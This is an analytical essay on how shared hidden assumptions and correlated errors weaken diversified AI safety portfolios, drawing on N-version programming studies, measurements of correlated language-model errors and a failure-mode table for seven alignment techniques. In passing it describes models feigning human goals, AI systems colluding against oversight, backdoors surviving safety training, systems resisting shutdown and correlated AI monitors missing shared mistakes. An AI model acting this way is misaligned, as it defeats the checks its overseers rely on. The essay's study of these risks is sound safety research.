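# Shared Hidden Assumptions in Diversified AI Safety Portfolios

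## How a shared assumption can undo a diversified portfolio

AI safety research and policy work aims to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or through systems that act against their developers' intentions. Nobody has yet found a method that guarantees safety, so AI companies, funders and governments support many kinds of work at once. People in the field often call this mix a portfolio, by analogy with an investor's holdings. Each effort is a bet because it succeeds only if certain things about the world are true. An investor who owns shares in twenty shipping companies has reduced the risk from poor management at any one of them, but not the risk that world trade collapses. Similarly, if most safety bets depend on the same condition, that condition is a shared assumption, and if it is false the bets can fail together, however different they look.

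### The work and the principle behind it

Evaluations test what an AI model can do and how it tends to behave. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind uses them against misuse. Its staff choose tasks that represent a dangerous ability, set a score above which the model could help someone do severe harm, and prepare safeguards for when a model reaches it. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people can.) Interpretability research tries to make AI systems understandable, often by examining the internal mechanisms behind their behaviour. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) describes a technique in which researchers present a model with material about honesty, find the pattern of internal activity that accompanies it, then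 add or subtract that pattern to steer the model.

Governance covers the laws, standards and company rules that constrain developers, and the bodies that enforce them. Shah and colleagues call technical work only half of the picture and look to governance to keep competing firms from undercutting one another on safety. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, supports international coordination because misuse or malfunction in one place can do harm anywhere. It gives the example of Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but still share safety information.

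Diversified portfolios rely on defence in depth, which means using several protections so that safety holds even if some of them fail. Dung and Mai explain it with the Swiss cheese model from accident research. Each protection is a slice, and its holes are failure modes, conditions under which there is a non-negligible chance that the technique does not provide safety. An accident normally happens only when the holes line up. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI takes aerospace, nuclear power and autonomous vehicles as its models, and stacks its safeguards so that all of them would have to fail before an incident could occur. The second update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes developers in general as adopting the strategy, with safeguards in training, at deployment and in monitoring afterwards. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that it had paused internal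 use of a new model after incidents and rebuilt the safety system around defence in depth.

Dung and Mai use round numbers to show both the appeal of the principle and its weak point. A single technique that fails one time in a hundred leaves a 1% risk. Ten techniques that each fail one time in ten leave a risk of one in ten billion, if their failures are independent and harm follows only when all ten fail. If the ten instead fail in exactly the same circumstances, the risk is 10%, which is no better than using one of them and ten times worse than using the single good technique. Correlated failures, which occur together more often than independent failures would, reduce the protection that comes from combining techniques.

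Dung and Mai ask their question about techniques for training and designing AI models. The same question applies to a portfolio that includes laws and treaties, though the common cause (the single condition or event that makes several protections fail at once) may be a fact about politics or the pace of progress.

### Three assumptions

Continuity is the assumption that AI capabilities grow without large sudden jumps. Shah and colleagues measure this growth against inputs. They expect no large jump in general capability as long as computing power, research effort and other inputs increase fairly gradually. They don't limit how fast capability can grow in calendar time, because they think it plausible that AI systems will automate research and so multiply the inputs. Capability could then rise smoothly with each unit of computing power and still gain in months what used to take years. A laboratory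 that tests each model before it trains the next may cope with that, but a legislature that takes two years to pass a law will not, so many governance bets also need continuity in calendar time.

OpenAI describes how assuming continuous progress changed its approach to safety. It once expected AGI to arrive in a single sudden jump. In that case, safety lessons come from treating current systems with more caution than their apparent power warrants, as OpenAI did with GPT‑2, an early language model that it at first withheld. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and releases each system partly to learn how to make the next one safe. Evaluations and interpretability also benefit from continuity, because a test or tool that works on today's model is good evidence about tomorrow's only if the two models are not too different.

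A legible warning is a sign of danger that people notice, trace to its cause and widely understand as danger, early enough to act on. Company rules that tighten when a model crosses a threshold need such a warning, as do laws that wait for evidence of harm. Casper and Mindermann describe the company thresholds as early warnings or red lines. The requirement is stricter than it may seem. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, an essay from the summer of 2026, lists eight criteria, among them that the event come early enough, that it surprise people, that they attribute it to AI, and that somebody have a workable response ready. People would notice a pandemic that someone started with AI's help, but they might not attribute it to AI. The origin of COVID-19 remains unresolved, and a pathogen need not carry any trace of the software that helped design it. The essay argues for halting frontier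 development now, and its grades for particular scenarios are judgements readers could dispute, but the criteria are useful without the grades.

Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems*, calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they are unlikely to deploy a system, or let others deploy it, while the problem remains unsolved. If a problem is illegible, there is a high risk that they go ahead anyway. Dai concludes that solving legible problems can do harm, because it brings deployment forward and leaves less time to solve the illegible ones. He also notes a counterargument, which he credits to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, that work on legible problems may build the knowledge needed to solve illegible ones. Whichever of them is right, a portfolio that contains only work on legible problems relies on the fatal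 problem being legible.

People may also see a warning and carry on. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to AGI in which the winner takes nearly everything. A disaster harms leader and follower alike, so a warning that raises everyone's estimate of the harm doesn't change the choice between leading and following. In the model, a warning helps only if it is severe enough to bring in new liability rules or agreements to share the winnings, since those change the payoffs. The result would be weaker in a race where second place was worth having. Still, a safety approach that relies on warnings may also rely on governments to act on them.

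A functioning state is a government with the skill, authority and will to do what a safety plan requires of it. Laws and treaties depend on such states, and so do evaluations whose results are meant to bind a company that would rather ignore them. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) warns that state and international institutions lack enforcement power and technical capacity, and that rapid progress may become possible only when a crisis has made the harm from inaction too great. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) propose that democratic governments avoid overregulation for now, build the capacity to regulate competently, and use it if the need becomes clear. They recommend starting early because this capacity takes a long time to build, so a government that waits for certainty may run out of time. Their strategy makes a functioning state more likely, but it still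 depends on the need becoming clear in time.

These conditions can fail together. In *takes on takeoff*, Leo Gao writes that after a sudden jump in capability, existing alignment techniques may stop working, warnings may come too late to act on, and coordinating a slowdown would be harder. Gradual growth, by contrast, implies a period when systems are capable enough to misbehave but too weak to do so decisively, which is when one would expect useful warnings. A funder who bets half the money on gradual progress and half on capable governments is therefore less diversified than the split suggests.

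### Covering assumptions as well as topics

The idea that a safety portfolio should be spread across assumptions dates back at least to Victoria Krakovna's *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* (2017). Krakovna, who also co-authored the DeepMind plan, wanted different teams to work under different assumptions because nobody knew what design, algorithm or objectives advanced AI would have. This would make it more likely that at least some of them were right.

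Her main example is how similar future AI systems will be to present ones. Researchers who expect future AI to run on algorithms like today's have good reason to experiment on today's systems and carry the lessons forward. Those who don't have more reason to work from first principles or look for alternative designs that would be safe. She adds that researchers also differ on how abstractly to state a safety problem, whether to specify the desired behaviour directly or have the system learn it from data, and whether to build AI as one unified system or out of many separately trained parts.

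She therefore considers a line of research worth funding if it helps to cover the space of reasonable assumptions. The theoretical work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was controversial, but she counted it as quite useful to the portfolio because it relied on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring. By the same test, studying a variety of problems is not enough to diversify a portfolio. If ten teams study ten different safety problems, all by experimenting on current systems, they all depend on future systems being similar to current ones. *Discussion on the machine learning approach to AI safety*, an account of a session that Krakovna ran with the researcher Jan Leike, examines assumptions that underlie the machine-learning approach as a whole. Grantmakers in other fields have met the problem too. In the discussion under the forum post *Uncorrelated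 bets*, one participant distinguishes "insidious correlation" from mere uncertainty, and a climate funder replies that grantmakers already try to avoid such correlations by making bets whose underlying uncertainties differ.

Krakovna's list covers only technical assumptions about how engineers will build AI and which methods might make it safe. It leaves out warnings, governments and continuity. Similarity is close to continuity, but a system could run on a familiar algorithm and still leap ahead in ability. Her criterion also doesn't determine how much to spend on an assumption that is reasonable but probably false, because that requires probabilities.

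### The arithmetic of joint failure

Call the shared assumption A, and let a be the probability that it holds. Bet number i fails with probability pᵢ if A holds and with probability qᵢ if A is false. Suppose also that in each of these two cases, taken separately, the bets fail independently of one another. To get the chance that all n bets fail, multiply their failure probabilities within each case, weight each product by the probability of its case, and add:

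P(all fail) = a × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ) + (1 − a) × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

An invented example shows how much the second term matters. Suppose there are four bets, any one of which would be enough for safety. A holds with probability 0.8, and each bet fails with probability 0.3 if A holds and 0.95 if it does not. Each bet then has a 43% chance of failing overall (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.95). The formula puts the chance that all four fail at 16.9% (0.8 × 0.3⁴ + 0.2 × 0.95⁴), about five times the 3.4% (0.43⁴) that results from treating the failures as independent. The case in which A is false accounts for 16.3 of the 16.9 percentage points.

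| Portfolio (invented figures) | Chance that every bet fails |
|---|---|
| Four bets, if failures were independent | 3.4% |
| Four bets that share A | 16.9% |
| Five bets that share A | 15.7% |
| Ten bets that share A | 12.0% |
| Four bets that share A, plus one weaker bet that does not need it | 10.2% |

The weaker bet in the last row fails 60% of the time whether or not A holds. Judged alone, it is the worst bet available, but it helps this portfolio more than six further bets of the better kind, and matching it would take ten. It is a hedge because it can still pay off when an assumption shared by the other bets is false. Dung and Mai likewise advise, without using numbers, that researchers should often prefer a technique whose failures are uncorrelated with the rest over a more reliable one whose failures are correlated with them.

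The example also shows when concentration is better. A funder's first bet should be of the stronger kind, which fails 43% of the time, compared with 60% for the hedge. The stronger kind is also slightly better for the second bet, because two bets that share A both fail 25.3% of the time, while one of them and the hedge both fail 25.8% of the time. From the third bet on, the hedge is clearly better. The choice also depends on confidence in A. A funder with four bets of the stronger kind would have to be more than 99% sure of A for a fifth to do more good than the hedge.

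The joint risk also depends on how much the bets depend on the assumption. If each bet failed only half the time when A was false, instead of 95% of the time, all four would fail in 1.9% of cases, compared with 1.3% if they were independent. Sharing an assumption that merely helps the bets therefore adds little risk. But if every bet is certain to fail without A, adding more bets of that kind cannot bring the joint risk below 1 − a, which here is 20%.

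A funder can also try to make A more likely. Raising its probability from 0.8 to 0.9 cuts the risk for the original four bets from 16.9% to 8.9%, a slightly larger reduction than the hedge provides. If A is the assumption that states function, money and effort can help by building state capacity. It is less clear how funding could make AI progress continuous.

The calculation is optimistic because it treats the bets as independent once A's truth or falsity is fixed. Even computer programs that separate teams wrote without contact have failed together, and any other weakness the bets share would make the true figure higher.

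### When the bets form a chain

The bets discussed so far are redundant, meaning that any one success is enough. Dung and Mai's ten techniques are redundant in this sense. Chained bets must all succeed, because each uses the output of another. Casper and Mindermann describe such a chain, writing that consequential development and deployment decisions are "predicated on" risk assessments. An evaluation detects a dangerous capability, a company or regulator accepts the finding, and someone then puts adequate safeguards in place. If the evaluation misses the capability, even an excellent regulator has no finding to act on.

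A shared assumption hurts a redundant portfolio, which needs only one success, but it helps a chain, in which every bet must succeed. If the four invented bets were independent, each with a 57% chance of success, all four would succeed 10.6% of the time. If they share A, all four succeed 19.2% of the time (0.8 × 0.7⁴, plus a negligible amount from the case in which A is false). The average number of successes is 2.28 out of four in both cases, but sharing an assumption makes it more likely both that all four bets fail and that all four succeed.

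This is an argument for some concentration. Once one link in a chain depends on continuity, making the other links work without it adds almost nothing, since the chain has probably already broken in a discontinuous world. The builders do better to make every link as strong as possible if continuity holds. Replacing one of the four links with the 60% hedge would lower the chain's chance of success from 19.2% to 11.0%. But adding the same hedge as a separate route that would be enough by itself raises the chance that at least one route works to 51.5%.

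Real portfolios mix the two structures, which are easy to confuse. Shah and colleagues plan two redundant lines of defence against a model that knowingly acts against its developers' wishes. They try to train the model well, and they add monitoring and access controls in case the training fails. However, they introduce safeguards against misuse only if an evaluation finds the model capable of causing severe harm. Refusal training, monitoring and restricted access may look like separate layers, but they all depend on the same test result. If the evaluation wrongly finds that the model lacks this capability, none of them will be in place.

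## Independently written programs that failed together

A shared test result is a visible link between safeguards. Software engineers have found that safeguards can also fail together without a visible link, because people who work separately on the same problem tend to make mistakes in the same places.

The evidence comes from N-version programming, which Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and a colleague proposed in the late 1970s. Several teams each write a version of a program from the same specification. The system runs every version on each input and adopts the majority output. Reliability estimates usually assumed that the versions would fail independently. By the mid-1980s, engineers had put pairs of separately written programs in control of the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310 and of railway signals around Gothenburg.

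### The 1986 experiment

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether independently written programs fail independently. Students wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work and accepted a version only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran every version on a million random inputs. They counted a version as failing on an input if any of its 241 results differed from those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

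Individually, the programs were very good. Six of the 27 never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. To test independence, Knight and Leveson used each version's failure rate to calculate how often two or more versions should fail on the same input if their failures were unrelated. They expected about 127 such inputs in a million but found 1,255. The difference was about 100 standard deviations, when 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level. On two of the inputs, eight versions failed at once.

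The shared faults Knight and Leveson examined each appeared in programs from both universities, so contact between classmates doesn't explain them. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in pure mathematics but not on a computer that rounds its numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, forgot that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as zero. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the programmers' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis rather than the specification, which an earlier experiment had already helped to debug.

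Avizienis and several of his former students objected that N-version programming is a rigorous development process, and that Knight and Leveson had studied a casual classroom imitation of it, on a small problem and with too little testing. They also pointed to an experiment at UCLA in which programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

Knight and Leveson answered their critics around 1990 in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They wrote that their versions had failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, a lower rate than any the UCLA group had published. They also said the UCLA experiment had not tested independence. Two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, so counting identical faults doesn't show whether programs fail independently. They added that UCLA's 64-page specification had prescribed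 many of the algorithms, which left programmers less room to differ.

The strongest part of the reply is a replication, in which a NASA group ran the same kind of analysis on 20 programs from four universities and also rejected the assumption that the programs failed independently. The programs were developed by a method close to the one the critics favoured. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) reports this work, and its co-authors include both Knight and John Kelly, one of the critics. The objection about scale has more force. No version in the 1986 experiment was much longer than 1,000 lines, and Knight and Leveson themselves said that the result might not extend to other programs.

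### The same experiment with AI programmers

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to AI coding agents, which are language models equipped to write, run and correct software. They combined 23 models, five agent systems and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, and 48 passed the acceptance test. The table compares the two experiments. The figures in the last row and the expected figure for the students are calculated from the papers' failure counts.

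| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | 27 | 48 |
| Inputs | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Inputs on which two or more versions failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Expected number if failures were independent | about 127 | about 115 |
| Average failures of a single version | about 700 | about 387 |
| Average failures of three versions that vote | about 40 | about 131 |
| Expected average for three versions if failures were independent | about 1 | less than 1 |

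Voting helped in both experiments, but much less than it would have if failures had been independent. The agents' failures coincided on fewer inputs than the students' did, which makes the agents look less correlated, but voting helped them less because many agents failed on the same inputs. To produce the average failure count for groups of three, about 18 of the 48 versions would have to fail at once on each of the 429 inputs.

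The benefit also depended heavily on which versions were combined. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, and found clusters of shared failures that spanned both programming languages and agent systems.

### Why separate work does not produce independent failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how this can happen without any contact between programmers. Imagine all the versions that programmers might write from a given specification. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of those versions that fail on it. This is a measure of how difficult the input is. Now pick two versions at random. On input x, both fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x). The chance that both fail on a randomly chosen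 input is therefore the average of θ² over all inputs, and the average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance:

P(both fail) = p² + Var(θ)

Here p is the average failure rate of a single version. If versions failed independently, two would fail together with probability p², so the variance of difficulty is the amount by which the actual probability exceeds p². This variance is zero only if every input is equally hard.

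Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, meaning that half of all versions fail on them, and no version fails on the rest. A single version then fails on 0.5% of inputs. Two versions both fail on a quarter of the hard inputs, or 0.25% of all inputs. That is 100 times the 0.0025% (0.005²) expected if failures were independent. If one version fails, the input must be hard, so the other version has an even chance of failing too.

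The same calculation applies to safety bets that share an assumption, with states of the world in place of inputs. In the earlier invented example, each bet failed 43% of the time. Squaring that gives 18.5%, and the variance across states adds 6.8 points, for a 25.3% chance that two such bets both fail.

Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how this affects larger groups. In one hypothetical case, no version fails on about 99% of inputs, and only 10% of versions fail on the hardest ones. Five versions that vote then fail about 100 times less often than a single version, whereas if failures were independent they would fail more than 100,000 times less often. Reaching a failure rate below one in a billion takes 17 versions, compared with five under independence. With voting, though not with redundant bets, adding versions can even make the system worse if more than half of all versions fail on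 some inputs, because a larger group is more likely to contain a wrong majority on those inputs.

These are averages over randomly chosen versions, but as Popov and Strigini (1998) pointed out in *Conceptual Models for the Reliability of Diverse Systems*, an engineer usually wants to know about one specific pair. The faults in that pair may never coincide or always coincide, and the engineer can't tell which from the average.

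Littlewood and Miller extended the model in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989) to versions that teams develop by deliberately different methods. Each method now has its own pattern of difficulty, θ_A and θ_B, and its own average failure rate:

P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, in which case versions made by different methods fail together less often than independent versions would.

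To extend the worked case, suppose a second method also fails half the time on 1% of inputs. If these are the same inputs, the two methods fail together 100 times as often as independence predicts. If half of the hard inputs are the same, they fail together 50 times as often. If one in a hundred is the same, they fail together exactly as often as independence predicts, and if none are, they never fail together. The second method is equally reliable in all four cases, which differ only in which inputs it fails on.

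Methods that look different may still fail on the same difficult inputs. The agents' programs had overlapping failures across three programming languages. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a study of generative models that write, defend and test software, cites similar work by Nogueira and colleagues, who found that combining models made failures less correlated but improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if failures were independent. The choice of models mattered far more than the language or prompt.

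### Errors that language models share

Several AI safety proposals use one language model to check another, so it matters whether the two models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

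Some of this agreement is unsurprising because, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, a question may have one wrong answer that is nearly right, and competent models will tend to choose it. Their measure also includes only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often models fail together.

Forecasting avoids the problem of tempting wrong answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' forecasts on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable here too, because an event that nobody could have foreseen makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. The human range also comes from other research, which used different questions.

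Using models from different companies reduces shared errors only a little. Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than other pairs, but by only about two percentage points on the first leaderboard and seven on the second. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examined language models that judge which of two answers is better. Leading models from different providers had an average error correlation of 0.42, almost the same as the 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. Across all six leading judges it was 0.44. Six such judges provide about as much information as two independent ones, by the standard formula for averaging correlated measurements.

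The correlation between a leading judge and an open-weight one, whose parameters anyone can download, was only 0.07. An open-weight judge is therefore a useful addition, even though the leading judges were more accurate on the same test. This result fits Kim and colleagues' finding, across all their data, that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even after controlling for company and, where known, design. Goel and colleagues reached the same conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), using public records of individual model answers. Their similarity measure corrects for accuracy, counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives each answer.

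Goel and colleagues see this as a problem for oversight, and they found that model judges favour models similar to themselves. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's, so any mistake the two shared was marked correct. The judges consistently overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, often most for models from the same company. If stronger models continue to share more errors, replacing an AI monitor with a better one will remove some mistakes but make the rest harder for a second monitor to catch.

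As with the invented bets, a strong but correlated addition can still be better than a weak, independent one. In a hiring simulation, Kim and colleagues had several firms use language models to rank applicants. The firms collectively hired the best people when each used a recent model from a different company, although these models were more correlated than randomly selected ones.

### Why pairwise comparisons can mislead

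These correlations each compare two models, and pairwise figures cannot determine how often a whole group fails together. Suppose three safeguards each fail half the time, and the first two fail independently. If the third fails whenever the first two have the same outcome, all three fail together a quarter of the time. If it fails whenever they have different outcomes, the three never fail together, although every pair is independent in both cases.

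Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 language models from 21 providers. All 67 were wrong on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%, more than twice the 2.1% to 2.3% that standard statistical models predicted from the pairwise correlations. With so few shared failures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%, and any problem with a faulty answer key would also count as a failure of all 67 models. But the pairwise predictions were too low, so checking a portfolio only by comparing its bets in pairs could understate the risk that they all fail together.

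A group of models can also contain the right answer and be unable to use it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models, and at least one of them was right 98.4% of the time. Their majority vote was right only 84.3% of the time, worse than the best single model's 90.5%. For safety bets, one success is therefore enough only under demanding conditions. It is enough if each safeguard can block a harmful action by itself, but not if five teams propose five ways to make a model safe, one of them works, and nobody can tell which.

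### From programs to safety strategies

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argued that even with software, no experiment can justify assuming that programs fail independently when the required failure rate is extremely low. Researchers cannot run a safety strategy a million times and may get only one trial, so a claim that strategies fail independently has to rest on an argument about what would make each one fail.

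Eckhardt and Lee's reasoning still applies, because it does not depend on repeated trials. Instead of frequencies, it can use degrees of belief about the circumstances a strategy may face. Separate teams, budgets and offices therefore remove only the dependence that comes from contact between the teams.

The size of the effect does not carry over to AI safety strategies. Coincident failures were ten times as common as expected in one experiment and about four times as common in another, but the programmers all worked on one task from one specification. Safety strategies such as interpretability and a treaty approach a problem from different directions, which is closer to Littlewood and Miller's model, and some combinations may do better than independence would predict.

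Most of these experiments used random inputs or ordinary test questions, but a person who wants to misuse a model, or a model that works against its developers, could search for the rare cases that defeat every safeguard. A low rate of joint failure in random tests may therefore offer little reassurance.

The measurements on language models apply most directly to safeguards that are also language models. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) recommends surrounding AI components with simpler systems, some of them conventional software that engineers can analyse thoroughly. Such guards should have different weaknesses from the AI they protect against. But a guard for a self-driving car may itself need AI to recognise other vehicles.

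Knight and Leveson observed that hardware designers work out which failures their components have in common, then change the design to remove those failures or make them rarer, rather than relying on chance to make the components fail differently. For a safety portfolio, the first step would be to list the conditions under which each technique fails and compare the lists.

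## Seven alignment techniques checked for the same weaknesses

Dung and Mai made such a comparison for seven alignment techniques, which are methods of training or designing an AI system so that it does not cause harm. They released their paper as a preprint in October 2025 and published it in July 2026 in the proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI's conference. They tried to estimate, very roughly, where the failures of real techniques lie between fully independent and perfectly correlated.

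Dung and Mai had no repeated trials to count, so they listed seven general failure modes, conditions that could defeat many kinds of technique, and considered whether each one would defeat each technique. They left out conditions that threaten only one narrow family. For example, having AI systems debate before a human judge works only if people are easier to persuade of truths than of falsehoods, but the other techniques don't depend on this.

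### The techniques and the conditions that could defeat them

Two of the techniques train a model on feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the first model learns to produce outputs that get high scores from the second. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces or supplements the human judgements with those of an AI evaluator that applies written principles.

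Three more techniques are meant for tasks that people cannot judge well unaided. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, a human judge picks the winner, and training rewards the winning system. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that the model will outperform its supervisor. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into easier parts for weaker AI systems, trains those systems to reproduce the combined result, and repeats the process with the resulting stronger systems.

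The remaining two techniques are representation engineering and Scientist AI. Representation engineering finds and adjusts the patterns of internal activity behind a model's behaviour. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own.

The seven failure modes are:

- Safety tax: developers are unwilling or unable to bear the cost of the technique, which usually takes the form of weaker performance.
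- Capability: AI systems become extremely capable, or their abilities grow very fast or in sudden jumps.
- Deception: early in development, models acquire a strong tendency to pretend that they share human goals.
- Collusion: AI systems that should check or train one another cooperate to defeat the process.
- Emergent misalignment: training on a narrow task produces bad behaviour in many other areas, as Betley and colleagues found when they trained models to write insecure code.
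- Evaluation: judging work on a task is not much easier than doing the task.
- Generalisation: a model carries its safety training over to new situations in a dangerous way, for example by behaving well only in situations like those it met in training.

In the table, "yes" means that Dung and Mai consider the condition a failure mode of the technique.

| | Safety tax | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Evaluation | Generalisation |
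|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| RLAIF | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

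### The reasoning behind the scores

RLHF depends on raters who can recognise good work. If a model makes a claim that people cannot check, raters cannot reward it for telling the truth, so extreme capability is a failure mode. RLHF can fail sooner when evaluation is difficult. If judging an answer is about as hard as producing one, raters will start to make serious mistakes before the model is far more capable than they are. Dung and Mai rule out collusion as a failure mode because the training signal comes from people and no small group of raters has much influence over it.

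RLAIF doesn't depend on human raters in the same way, but Dung and Mai know of no demonstration that it works when the evaluator is substantially weaker than the model it trains. If one generation of AI were suddenly much more capable than the last, the older system might give the newer one useless feedback. Weak-to-strong generalisation has the same problem, since it relies on each generation to help train the next. Debate could fail because it relies on human judges. Gorillas could not judge a debate between humans in any format, and people might be no better at judging one between superintelligent systems.

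All four techniques therefore have a "yes" under capability, but different events would make them fail. If capabilities rose steadily to far above human level, RLHF would fail, but RLAIF might still work because each evaluator would be only slightly weaker than the model it trained. After a sudden jump that ended below human level, people could still judge the new model even if the previous model could not. Dung and Mai put both events in one column, which makes the techniques' failures look more correlated than they are. Only a jump to far above human level would clearly make all four fail, and Google DeepMind's plan assumes that large jumps will not happen.

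The entries under deception are more debatable. Dung and Mai give debate a "no" because mathematical results show that, under idealised conditions, honest strategies can succeed even against much stronger opponents, so debate can reveal that a system is deceptive if it works. They also acknowledge that good enough feedback might prevent deception in weak-to-strong generalisation, yet they give that technique a "yes". They credit only debate with what it would achieve if it succeeded.

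Representation engineering gets a "yes" under deception because engineers apply it after a model has acquired its capabilities. A model that had already learned to deceive might fool the technique or stop people from using it. The technique gets a "no" under emergent misalignment because researchers have traced that behaviour to internal patterns associated with "evil" personas, which engineers could look for and suppress. It gets a "no" under capability because, Dung and Mai claim, a method that finds the circuits behind a behaviour will probably work however capable the system is. They give no experimental evidence for this. They note that the technique might fail if important behaviours are not linked to stable internal representations, a weakness that has no column in the table.

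Scientist AI avoids several failure modes by design. It is meant to have no goals of its own, so it arguably cannot deceive people in pursuit of them. It also doesn't rely on alignment training, so it cannot generalise badly from that training. However, goals might emerge in any sufficiently capable system, and even a system that only answers questions might manipulate its users.

### Why the cheap techniques fail together

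RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation share five of the seven failure modes, and the last two techniques have exactly the same ones. According to the table, a developer who already uses RLAIF would gain no further protection by adding weak-to-strong generalisation, and would gain protection only against collusion by adding RLHF. These three techniques are also the easiest for developers to afford and combine. Among the techniques with different weaknesses, Scientist AI and iterated amplification would cost much more, and Dung and Mai know of no leading AI system that uses debate. Representation engineering also has different weaknesses, but the table lists it as having a low safety tax and only two failure modes.

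This pattern arises because the three techniques that are easiest to adopt all fit the standard way of building a language model. Developers first train the model on a vast amount of text, then refine it with examples of good answers and with feedback. The model acquires most of its abilities in the first stage, including any tendency to deceive and any bad personas, and all three techniques then try to correct the result by judging its outputs. They are easy to adopt because they leave the standard process almost unchanged, but for the same reason they share its weaknesses. Iterated amplification avoids some of these weaknesses by changing how a model acquires its abilities, but it requires a person to break down every task, which is why nobody has built a leading system that way.

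The safety tax tends to keep developers within this cluster. Dung and Mai give the extreme example of building only AI systems as capable as those of 2010. Such systems could not cause a catastrophe, but developers would forgo so much that many would refuse to stop there. Smaller sacrifices also give developers a reason to refuse, though a weaker one, and competition strengthens it. *We have no Science of safe AI*, from the International Center for Future Generations, describes companies and nations that often put speed before safety in a race for dominance. A company that chooses its safety techniques separately, each for its low safety tax, may unintentionally end up with several that fail under the same conditions.

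Hubinger and colleagues, whose experiment Dung and Mai cite, showed that standard techniques can fail together in practice. They trained models to have a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appeared only when the prompt contained a particular trigger. They could not remove it with RLHF, with further training on examples of good behaviour, or with adversarial training on inputs designed to provoke failures, even when they combined these techniques. Because they planted the backdoor deliberately, the experiment doesn't show how often such behaviour would arise by accident.

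Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects could develop the more expensive techniques, since they would be under less commercial pressure, and that political action could make developers more willing to accept a safety tax. Both suggestions would reduce the technical correlation, but both would depend on a functioning state. They also propose holding some techniques in reserve. For example, if systems began to resist being shut down, developers could switch to a form of training that made such resistance less likely. This would help only if developers could recognise the problem in time.

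### Combining debate with representation engineering

Dung and Mai see a large opportunity in combining debate with representation engineering. Debate would guard against deception, and representation engineering would guard against extreme capability, collusion, emergent misalignment and difficulty of evaluation. They conclude that the combination prevents almost all the failure modes. The exception is generalisation, where the table has a "yes" for both techniques. For debate to work, a model that learns to be honest in debates must stay honest elsewhere. Representation engineering may teach a model to hide its deception better instead of removing it, particularly if engineers use the measurements to train the model. Both techniques would therefore fail if a model were honest only in debates and concealed the internal signs of its dishonesty.

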